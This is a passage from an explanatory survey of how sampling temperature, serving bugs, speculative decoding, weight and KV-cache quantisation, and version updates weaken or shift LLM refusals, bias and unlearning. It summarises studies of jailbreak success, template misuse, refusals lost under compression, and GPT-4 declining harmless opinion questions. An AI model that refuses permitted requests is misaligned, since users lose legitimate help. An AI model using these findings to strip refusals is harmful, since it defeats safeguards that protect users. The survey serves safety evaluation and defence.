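Not every lost refusal is dangerous, because Howard and colleagues counted all the prompts that a model refused, including harmless ones it should have answered. Garbled answers also count as lost refusals in the averages. Qwen3.8-27B had the worst single result, keeping only 84.0% of its refusals on one test set at temperature 2, but up to 7% of its answers there were garbled. However, the judges may have slightly overcounted refusals. They agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 45 of 50 answers, and they labeled the other five as refusals when most of the annotators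 did not.

Temperature changes the wording of refusals more than their number. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, judges counted 95.6% of samples as refusals at temperature 1 and 92.5% at temperature 2. But the share that opened with a standard phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, so a test that searched only for those phrases would greatly overstate the drop in refusals.

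When a model answered a prompt harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7–1.4% of its sampled responses to that prompt at temperature 2 were harmful.

### Why studies disagree about which settings matter

Earlier studies had reached different conclusions. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested decoding settings on two small DeepSeek reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. As the temperature rose to 1.2, the share of requests to which one model gave only safe answers fell from 30% to less than 20%. Changing top-p or top-k made little difference. *S-Eval* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama 2, and found that raising top-p made models less safe, while raising top-k did so only up to a point.

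Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *SORRY-Bench* that sampling had little effect on refusals. They gave six models 440 unsafe requests, once with greedy decoding and once at a temperature of 0.7. Compliance rates differed by at most five percentage points and were slightly lower with sampling in four of the six models.

The results conflict partly because 0.7 is a mild setting. In the two-token example, the model would comply only about once in 300 attempts at that temperature. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a range of temperatures. Qi, Lyu and colleagues tested temperatures from 0 to 0.8 with top-p at 0.9, and their three models refused about 99% or more of harmful requests at every setting. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that harmful answers to disguised requests became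 much more common once the temperature passed 0.8. Raising top-p and top-k also increased harmful answers in those tests, but temperature had the largest effect.

The studies also differ in which prompts they count. Yuan and colleagues used only prompts that a model had answered safely under greedy decoding, so the safety score started at 100% and could only fall. Xie and colleagues used every request, so new refusals could offset lost ones.

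Howard and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful prompts under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, an average run lost about 75 of those refusals but gained about 40 on prompts that the model had answered before. The new refusals offset about half of the lost ones, so the overall refusal rate fell only from 78.4% to 75.7% and understated how many of the original refusals were lost.

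Counting several samples widens the gap further. Jiang and colleagues sampled five answers to each request and reported both the share of individual answers that were safe and the share of requests for which all five were safe. For Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, these shares were 72.7% and 41.7% on one test. The second measure suits a product with a "try again" button, since a user needs only one harmful answer. It is also less stable when the test is small. Jiang and colleagues used sets of 50 and 60 requests for their main sampling tests. If they used the same sets to vary the temperature, a drop of ten percentage points is only five or six requests.

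The dispute over top-p probably has more to do with the models and prompts. Truncation removes only unlikely tokens. The smaller of the two DeepSeek models gave safe answers only 35% of the time on one test and 48% on the other, so the tokens that led to harm were probably among its most likely and would remain after any truncation. Yuan and colleagues selected prompts for which the most probable answer was safe. For those prompts, the harmful alternative is more likely to be near the cut-off, where the top-p setting determines whether it is kept.

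Their lowest value of top-p, zero, also leaves only the most probable token, so it is equivalent to greedy decoding. Some of the effect they attribute to top-p may therefore come from simply turning sampling on. For top-k, they argue convincingly that once k is large enough to include the tokens that separate a safe answer from an unsafe one, raising it further adds only tokens that the software will hardly ever pick.

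None of these studies tried every combination of settings on the same models and prompts, so this account remains partly a guess. It suggests that whether a setting is safe depends on the model and the other settings. Top-p at 0.9 could protect a model that strongly prefers to refuse but do nothing for one that often complies, and at a high enough temperature it could fail to protect either.

### Checking for a refusal before sampling

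Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding as a remedy. Before sampling, the software starts a greedy answer and compares it with a list of phrases that typically open that model's refusals. As soon as the text no longer matches any of them, the software discards it and samples a new answer to the original prompt at the chosen temperature. If the text keeps matching, the software completes the greedy refusal and returns it.

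This works because refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 times under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". When the models answered a prompt, the check needed only one to three extra tokens on average.

At temperature 2, the method raised the average share of refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to 1.5–11.9%, depending on the model. The check added only 2.2–4.3% to the median response time for prompts the models answered, because the software can reuse its work on the prompt. Writing a full greedy answer first protected refusals equally well but nearly doubled that time.

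A faster version predicts a refusal from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and skips the check when the prediction is confident. It added at most 0.5% to the median time, although for six of the seven models this figure excludes the time spent reading the internal state.

Screening prompts with a separate safety classifier preserved about as many refusals as refusal-gated decoding, but it affected more of the prompts that a model would have answered. On one test set, a screening method applied greedy decoding to up to 77% of these prompts, so users would have lost the variety that the high temperature was meant to provide. Refusal-gated decoding did not change the decoding for at least 98.1% of such prompts.

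The method can't make a model safer than it is under greedy decoding. If fine-tuning on harmless data has already changed the most probable answer from a refusal to a helpful one, as in many of the experiments on Alpaca and Dolly, the method has no refusal to preserve. It also preserves mistaken refusals. The share of harmless prompts that models answered was 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower with the method than with ordinary sampling at temperature 2.

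The list misses some refusals because they open in an unusual way, for example by changing the subject or criticising the request. The check missed about a fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, although most of the sampled answers to those prompts were refusals. Howard and colleagues built part of each model's list from that model's own refusals. Fine-tuning may change how a model phrases refusals, so a team that fine-tunes one should probably rebuild the list afterwards.

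They also switched off reasoning in the models that offered it and limited answers to 128 tokens. A reasoning model generates its reasoning before its answer, so the software might take much longer to detect a coming refusal. The small delays they report may not carry over to such models.

### Decoding settings and social bias

Raising the temperature can raise or lower a bias score because it brings the probabilities of the possible outputs closer together. Suppose that in a sentence about a surgeon, a model gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30%. With greedy decoding, the model always writes "he". With sampling, it writes "he" 70% of the time at temperature 1 and about 60% of the time at temperature 2, so it looks less biased at the higher temperature. But if the model agrees with a prejudiced statement 30% of the time at temperature 1, it would agree about 40% of the time at temperature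 2 and look more biased.

*Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) reports that greedy decoding gave disproportionately high bias ratios for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, though with only one answer per prompt. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests bias in a Nepali context, average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature went from 0 to 1. Top-p had only a slight effect on agreement. When the models instead completed text in their own words, bias changed with temperature, but in no consistent direction.

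The effect of temperature on bias in generated code varies between models. *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (2023) found that bias in programs written by CodeGen-6B stayed relatively high at temperatures from 0.3 to 0.5 and fell above 0.6. Bias was highest with top-p at 0.8. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested four models and found no temperature that minimised bias in all of them. In three, bias did not steadily rise or fall as temperature changed. In the fourth, Google's codechat-bison, bias was lowest at a low temperature (19.36% at 0.2). There is little reason to expect a simple trend, because a program contains many choices and a higher temperature can also break the code.

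These studies show that bias scores measured with different decoding settings can't be safely compared. If a team debiased a model and also raised its temperature before measuring bias again, it could not tell which change had affected the score. The studies did not compare models before and after debiasing, so they don't establish that a decoding setting can undo a debiasing fix.

Temperature also complicates the test with paired loan applications. With sampling, a model may approve an application on one run and reject the same application on the next. A tester who changes only the applicant's sex would need to run each version several times before attributing different decisions to bias.

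## How software updates and compression change behaviour

Updating the software that handles requests to a model can change the model's answers even when its training and temperature stay the same. This software first puts the conversation into the model's chat template. A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. The software fills in any sampling settings the request left out, groups the request with others into a batch, and runs the model on the batch. It picks a token, repeats the computation until the answer is complete, and turns the tokens back into text. A filter may check the answer before the user sees it.

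An update can change any of these steps without changing the model's name. The host may also quantise the model, which alters the stored weights, but people usually treat the compressed copy as the same model.

### Templates, tokenisers, defaults and filters

Developers safety-train models on conversations in a fixed template, with markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. If an update drops or misplaces a marker, the model receives text in a format that was rare in that training, and its refusals may weaken. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) cites two studies of the template's effects. In *ChatBug*, Fengqing Jiang and others found that departing from the template can lead a safety-trained model to produce unsafe text. Elisabeth Kirsten and others found similar bias scores with and without the template,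 although extra refusals lowered the bias in some cases. *ChatBug* concerns deliberate misuse, so it is evidence that the template matters for safety, but it does not measure how often faulty updates cause harm.

The tokeniser has to match the model too. Template markers normally have their own token numbers. If a new tokeniser splits a marker into ordinary tokens, the text still looks right in the logs, but the model receives different numbers. This probably has the same effect as a broken template.

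A model's default sampling settings often come from a file that accompanies it. For *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models with the temperature, top-p and top-k from this file, generation_config.json, or from vLLM, a widely used serving program. They note that most requests use such defaults. Editing the file, or moving to software with other defaults, could raise the temperature an app runs at even if its own code hasn't changed, and a higher temperature can make the model refuse somewhat less often.

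Updating a filter can let more harmful answers through, as can fine-tuning it. A filter can also fail without changing, for example if new serving software sends it answers in a format it can't read.

### Why greedy decoding can give different answers

Greedy decoding, which should always give the same answer to the same prompt, often doesn't on a busy server, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

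Running a language model involves a huge number of such sums. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast numerical code, the order of addition depends on the shape of the data, which depends on the batch. A prompt can therefore get slightly different scores when it shares a batch with other prompts.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, examines why the output of hosted models varies even at a temperature of zero. It attributes the variation mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size. A user's answer can thus depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. In passages that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the lab rejects the common explanation that processor cores working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order, because a typical run of a model usually contains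 no step in which that order would matter.

The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If the token that opens a refusal scores 12.25 and one that opens a helpful answer scores 12.1875, a rounding change of one step in each score can swap their order, and that single swap at the first token can turn a refusal into help. If the refusal token leads by 3, changes of that size make no difference.

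Batching seems to change refusals only rarely. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports no overall effect of batching on refusals, in a test that could detect a change of about 4.7 percentage points. A few verdicts did flip, more often towards unsafe answers. Those flips disappeared when the researchers used batch-invariant code, which gives the same results however requests are batched. On a service with millions of users, a flip rate too low for this test to detect could still produce many unsafe answers.

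### Three faults at Anthropic

Serving software can also contain bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three that overlapped in August and early September.

The earliest problem began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

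On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in replies, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault was in the code that picks tokens. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and the code sometimes dropped that token from the candidates. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August they rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate search for the top tokens. This search sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

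Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company has since switched to an exact search and decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

Anthropic describes a loss of quality and reports no effect on safety. Losing the most probable token could in principle weaken refusals, since that token often begins a refusal. But the same fault could spoil a harmful answer, and the account includes no refusal rates for the period.

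### Speculative decoding

Some servers save time with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. With greedy decoding, the large model computes its top token at each position. The software keeps the draft tokens up to the first mismatch and inserts the large model's token there, and the draft model continues from that point. The output should be exactly what the large model would have produced alone, however poor the draft.

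*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, June 2026) tested whether speculative decoding in real software produces the same output as the large model alone. The main experiment used three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models in vLLM and collected 16,783 samples. Under the strict form of checking, 2,592 of 2,859 outputs (90.7%) were identical to the large model's. Kadadekar attributes the differences to rounding, and only ten of the 267 outputs that differed changed a safety verdict.

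Kadadekar tested variations with a further 48,072 samples. One used a draft model retrained to prefer harmful answers, which on its own refused only 2% of harmful prompts. All 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those with the normal draft model. Quantising the draft model made no difference either. This is strong evidence that an unsafe draft model doesn't affect greedily decoded answers in this software.

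The test was narrower than the total of 48,072 samples suggests. Half of those samples came from repeating the main experiment with two random seeds, which have no effect at a temperature of zero, and the outputs for the two seeds were identical. Of the 953 different prompts, only 468 concerned safety, and 100 were harmful requests from AdvBench. Another 4,006 samples came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights, but Kadadekar never ran that model without a draft, so its refusal rate of 83.9% has no baseline. Where outputs did differ, the test could reliably detect only changes of about seven or eight points or more for any one pair of models.

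The wording of outputs changed most when Kadadekar switched the number format from fp16 to bf16. The detailed results report that 36–53% of outputs stayed identical, while the abstract reports that 36–53% changed. Either way, the wording changed often, but AdvBench refusals moved by at most one point and results on a second set of harmful prompts by up to 2.7 points.

None of this covers temperatures above zero, where some systems use a looser check to gain speed, so a token that the draft model prefers is more likely to be kept. Kadadekar also left out newer methods in which the draft branches into several possible continuations.

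### How quantisation works

Quantisation rounds the weights themselves. In its simplest form, the software takes a group of weights and rounds each to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size, max|w|/2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the largest weight is 200. The step is 1.5625 with eight bits but 25 with four, so four-bit rounding turns every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 into zero. Real weights are far smaller, but the proportions are the same. Two more elaborate methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to limit the error that rounding causes.

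Like batching, quantization shifts the token scores, and at four bits it can shift them much further. The top-scoring token usually stays the same if it leads by a wide margin, but it may change if the scores are nearly tied.

### Bias after quantisation

Hua, Lotfi and Chen ran the largest study of how quantisation affects social bias. They tested ten chat models from the Llama, Ministral and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, each in its original form and in five quantised versions, one with 8-bit weights and four with 4-bit. The 60 models each answered about 85,000 questions from 13 bias datasets, giving 5.1 million answers in total.

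Nine of the datasets offer fixed options. For these, Hua and colleagues didn't ask the model to write anything. They scored each option by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities and took the highest-scoring option as the answer:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

Here L is the number of tokens in the option, and each p is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. Taking the L-th root keeps long options from scoring lower just because they are long. For the other four datasets, the models wrote free text with greedy decoding, and Llama Guard 3 labelled it.

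After quantisation, up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall bias score, because flips in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The overall score changed significantly in 11.4% of comparisons, about equally often for better and for worse. Quantisation therefore did not consistently bring bias back, which may explain why earlier studies of the same question disagreed.

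The answers that flipped were mostly ones the model had been unsure about. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty with normalised entropy:

H = −(Σ q_k log q_k) / log K

K is the number of options and q_k is the probability of option k. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all options are equally likely. Answers with H above 0.66 flipped 10–20% of the time. For most datasets, fewer than 2% of answers with H below 0.33 flipped. Depending on the dataset, uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip as confident ones.

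On BBQ, the test with the "can't be determined" option, values of H clustered around 0.63, which is what the formula gives when two of three options have a probability of 50% each and the third has none. The models gave almost no weight to "can't be determined" and split the rest almost evenly between the two people in the scene, so a small change in scores was enough to switch their answer. On another dataset, SocialStigmaQA, they were nearly certain that the answer was "can't tell", and fewer than 1% of answers flipped. When Hua and colleagues trained a model to be less certain before they quantised it, more of its answers flipped. This supports a causal link between uncertainty and flipping, although the training may have changed more than the model's certainty.

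The number of bits per weight affected bias scores more than model size did. With 8-bit weights, about 2% of overall bias scores changed significantly, compared with 9–13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not reliably more stable. Quantisation also changed how models ranked on fairness. On a dataset of multi-turn conversations, one 4-bit method moved Qwen2.5-3B from fifth place to first and Llama-3.2-1B from second to fourth. A company that picks the least biased model and then compresses it may no longer have the least biased one.

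Some groups fared much worse than others. Biased answers about men rose by 18.6% in one 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and biased answers about short people fell by 14.1% in one 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B. The paper's introduction attributes both changes to the same model, but its detailed results show that they came from different models. It is fairer to compare averages over all the quantised versions of Qwen2.5-14B, where biased answers rose by 7% for men and fell by 10.3% for short people. Over all the models, the changes were only +1.6% and −1.1%. The largest changes are the extremes among many combinations of model, method and group, so chance probably accounts for part of their size.

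The 21% figure for flips is also less reliable than it looks. It comes from the multi-turn dataset, where Llama Guard labelled the answers. A graduate student checked 200 pairs of answers from three other free-text datasets and agreed with only 64% of the changes that Llama Guard had flagged. The comparable figure was 13–14% for BBQ and a word-association test, which have fixed answer options and so don't need a judge.

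The study tested models that nobody had specially debiased, so it doesn't measure whether a debiasing fix survives quantisation. But a fix that makes the fair answer only slightly more likely than the alternative creates the kind of near-tie that flipped most often.

### Refusals after quantisation

Teams often check a compressed model by the quality of its ordinary answers, but this can miss a large drop in refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 quantised versions of six models, the largest with about seven billion weights, with less compressed versions of the same models. In nine, quality held or improved while refusals fell by at least ten percentage points, and a tenth version narrowly missed the quality limit. The table includes all ten. GGUF is a family of formats popular for running models on personal computers.

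| Format | Versions tested | Quality held but refusals fell | Largest change in refusal rate, by judge model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The number of bits is a poor guide to safety. The 4-bit GGUF versions barely changed, though Kadadekar rejected one of the six, while some of the 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions lost most of their refusals. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, refusals fell by 68 points while answers became 8.5 points more similar to the reference answers.

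That 68-point fall is larger than any in the table's last column, apparently because it was measured by matching refusal phrases instead of by using the judge model. The versions that lost refusals also tended to open their remaining refusals in more varied ways, so phrase matching probably exaggerates the loss. But some falls measured with the judge model also exceeded 50 points, so phrase matching doesn't account for all of the loss. When a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, all ten cases remained.

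Kadadekar also found that the internal direction associated with refusal was almost the same as the original in every AWQ and GPTQ version examined, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 means identical). Compression seems to have preserved the models' internal representation of refusal but reduced its effect on their responses, much as in the routing account of fine-tuning.

In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one medical exam better than any other model when quantised to four bits, but its refusal rate on a medical safety test fell by 17.8%, the largest drop of any model. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression sometimes strengthens refusals instead, and that moderate 4-bit quantisation has in some cases preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

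### Compressing the cache

A host can also save memory without changing the weights, by storing the KV cache in fewer bits. This cache holds two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, so that the software doesn't have to compute them again as the model generates text. In long conversations the cache takes up most of the memory, and many servers compress it this way.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested KV cache quantization on 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and measured the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3%, but its perplexity had already risen sharply at six bits,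 so a routine perplexity check would have caught the problem. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% with a 3-bit cache and 91.8% with a 2-bit one.

Very coarse compression can make a model comply with more unsafe requests and also refuse more harmless ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

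The effect also appears with settings that real servers use. In vLLM, an 8-bit cache format called fp8_e5m2 removed 30.3% of Qwen's refusals, and another, fp8_e4m3, removed 7.1%. A simulated 8-bit cache with evenly spaced values removed only 0.2%. All three use eight bits, but the fp8 formats use some of them to record a number's magnitude. In e5m2, only two bits remain for the number's digits, so the only values it can store between 1 and 2 are 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. A customer whose host switches this setting on would still see the same model name and weights.

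Xu and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to channels sharing a rounding step. The keys and values consist of many channels, a few of which have much larger ranges than the rest. If all the channels share one step, the channel with the largest range determines its size. For example, if one channel has a range of 100 and another a range of 1, four bits divide the range of 100 into 15 intervals of about 6.7, so nearly everything in the smaller channel rounds to the same value. If refusal depends on that smaller channel, the model loses the ability to refuse, while ordinary prediction hardly suffers because it draws on all the channels.

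Giving every channel its own step should then help. By Xu and colleagues' formula, this removes a share of the squared rounding error in the channels that matter for refusal equal to

1 − (average of R_c²) / R²

where R_c is the range of each of those channels and R is the largest range of any channel. In the example the share is 99.99%. If refusal depends on the large channels instead, the share is close to zero. In the experiments, separate steps restored most refusals in some models, such as Gemma-2, but were unreliable in others, such as Llama and Qwen.

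Speculative decoding does not prevent this, because the large model's check determines which drafted tokens are kept. When Xu and colleagues ran Qwen with a 4-bit cache and used it to check another model's drafts, the refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero. The speed and the share of accepted tokens stayed within a plausible range, so the operator would have had no warning.

### Unlearned text that returns

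Compression can also undo unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used several methods to make models forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. With the methods that also protected the models' other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Eight-bit quantisation made little difference.

In one experiment, a model's score for reproducing the Harry Potter books word for word fell from 99.8 to 13.0 after unlearning, then rose to 75.6 after 4-bit quantisation. Quantising the original model lowered its score to 85.3, so the unlearned model scored 89% as high as the original when both were quantised.

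Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. To protect a model's other abilities, developers unlearn in very small steps, so each weight ends up close to where it started. Compression then often rounds the original and changed weights to the same value, which makes the compressed model nearly identical to a compressed copy of the model before unlearning.

This explanation is incomplete, because small changes can survive rounding when many weights share them. If the rounding step is 25 and unlearning raises every weight by 1, about 4% of the weights will cross a rounding boundary, because they start at different distances from one. Each of those rises by 25, so the average change is still 1. Yuan and Yuan make this argument in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (December 2026), and trace much of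 the failure to an earlier rounding step, during unlearning itself.

Many unlearning programs store the weights in bf16, where the gap between neighbouring numbers depends on their size. Between 2^e and 2^(e+1), the gap is 2^(e−7). After each training step, the program rounds every new weight to the nearest available number, so a weight that has moved by less than half a gap returns to its old value. For a weight of 0.01, the gap is about 0.00006, and a change of 0.00001 is rounded away. The same change does alter a weight of 0.001, because the gap there is only about 0.000008. The larger weights therefore never move, however many steps the training takes, and all the unlearning ends up in weights close to zero. Some 4-bit formats then round most of those weights to zero or close to it, whether or not they have changed.

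When Yuan and Yuan ran the program that Zhang and colleagues had used, 83% of the weights were unchanged at the end. They then changed only the rounding, from ordinary to stochastic. Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with odds that keep the average correct, so small changes add up. After ten passes through the news data, followed by 4-bit compression, the score for reproducing the articles was 30.2 with ordinary rounding and 0.09 with stochastic rounding.

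That comparison overstates the remedy's benefit, because by then the models had been pushed far beyond ordinary forgetting. Yuan and Yuan also stopped training earlier, when the models still remembered some of the text. Compression then raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 with stochastic rounding, averaged over three runs. Stochastic rounding also led to larger changes overall, which probably explains part of the benefit. It destroyed knowledge that some models were supposed to keep, so a team would have to adjust the learning rate or stop training sooner.

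The effect of 4-bit quantisation also depends on its type. Zhang and colleagues found GPTQ and AWQ about as harmful to unlearning as simple rounding, but didn't report how many weights shared a step size. Yuan and Yuan found that almost no unlearned text returned when each group of 128 weights had its own step size, and that much more returned when GPTQ used one step size for a whole channel.

Most of these tests concern copyrighted text, and the results may not carry over to dangerous knowledge. On questions about cyberattacks, Yuan and Yuan found no severe rebound after compression in Zephyr-7B. In a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, they applied unlearning to four of the 64 layers, but ordinary rounding stopped it from working even before compression. A team that tested only the compressed version might wrongly blame quantisation for the failure.

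Several groups have designed unlearning methods to survive compression. Zhang and colleagues used larger update steps, but only in the parts of the model most closely tied to the unwanted text. In two of four Harry Potter experiments, the score for reproducing the books stayed at zero after 4-bit quantisation, but in one of those two the model also lost all its ability on a test of general facts. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) train the unlearned model until its token scores differ from the original's by a margin based on the quantisation step, and report that the forgetting then survives at four bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses LoRA for the same purpose. *KUDA* (2026), which works on the model's internal states, reports no consistent return of copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge at eight or four bits, although 4-bit compression made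 the models somewhat less useful.

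## Whether new model versions keep the safety of old ones

Fine-tuning and compression alter an existing model, but a provider's new version may change the weights, the system prompt and the filters together, and customers can't see which of them changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early and much-discussed attempt to measure the effect of new versions, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models that then ran ChatGPT. They used a temperature of 0.1 and the default system prompt.

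The safety test used 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and every reply was labelled by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in March and five in June. GPT-3.5 answered two and then eight, an increase that could be chance. When the questions were combined with a known jailbreak, a prompt written to get round refusals, GPT-4 answered 78 in March and 31 in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100 and then 96. By this measure, GPT-4 became clearly safer in three months and GPT-3.5 changed little.

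GPT-4 also stopped answering many harmless questions. Its response rate on 1,506 opinion poll questions fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Some people would call that over-refusal, while others would prefer a chatbot that doesn't give opinions. Its replies to the sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it no longer explained its refusals.

Overall scores hid many changes in individual answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a US medical exam fell by only 0.8 points between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Sampling alone can't explain changes on that scale. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, whereas 27% differed between the two versions.

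### The dispute over prime numbers

The finding that drew the most attention was about math, not safety. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the figures as first published, in which GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had made its best model much less intelligent.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When the critics tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that GPT-4 had lost no mathematical ability, because neither version had been checking for factors. They also objected to the programming test. The June version had begun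 to put formatting marks around its code, and the test failed such code without checking whether the program itself was correct.

Chen and colleagues then revised the paper. On a test that now included 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a smaller but still large drop, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The critics were right about the code. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10% when the researchers tested its raw output, but rose from 52% to 70% when they first removed everything that wasn't code.

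The score of 84% seems to contradict the critics' claim that the March version was only guessing. The results probably differ because the two groups used different composite numbers. The critics left out any with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 19 in 20 composite numbers have such a factor. The March version could probably find small factors but not larger ones. It also depended on the instruction to work step by step, without which it scored 59.6%, not far above the June version's 51.0%. By June, GPT-4 no longer followed the instruction, and its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to four.

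The critics distinguished a model's capabilities, which it acquires mainly in pretraining, from its behaviour, which fine-tuning can change cheaply and often. They saw evidence only of changed behaviour. A person who wants help with mathematics may therefore be able to bring the ability back with a different prompt. But refusing a dangerous request is itself a behaviour, so a model can become less safe even if its capabilities stay the same.

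These swings may also be atypical. Chen and colleagues cite ChatLog, a project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and mostly found shifts of less than 5% on common benchmarks.

### How researchers compare working code with secure code

Two versions three months apart can't show a trend. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested the security of code written by seven families of models, over three successive releases of each. Two of the families are proprietary (Google's and OpenAI's) and five are open-weight (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax). The study covered 32 models, including the smaller, cheaper ones that some families offer beside their flagships.

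Each model completed 119 short programming tasks from the CWEval benchmark, in C, C++, Go, JavaScript or Python. The tasks involve 31 types of security weakness, but the prompts don't mention security, just as a busy programmer might not. The researchers collected 100 programs per task from each model, or 380,800 in all. One set of tests checked whether each program did its job. Another ran it on an input designed to trigger the weakness, so a program failed only if it behaved insecurely.

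Suppose that n is the number of programs a model wrote for each task (here 100), that p_i of its programs for task i work, and that b_i both work and pass the security test. The study then uses these measures:

func@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − p_i, k) / C(n, k)]

func-sec@k = the same, with b_i in place of p_i

functionality-security gap: Δ_sec(k) = func@k − func-sec@k

conditional vulnerability rate: CVR = (p − b) / p

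C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so func@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts works. For a single attempt (k = 1), func@k is the share of programs that work, and the gap is the share that work but are insecure. In the last formula, p and b are totals over a group of tasks, such as all tasks that test one weakness.

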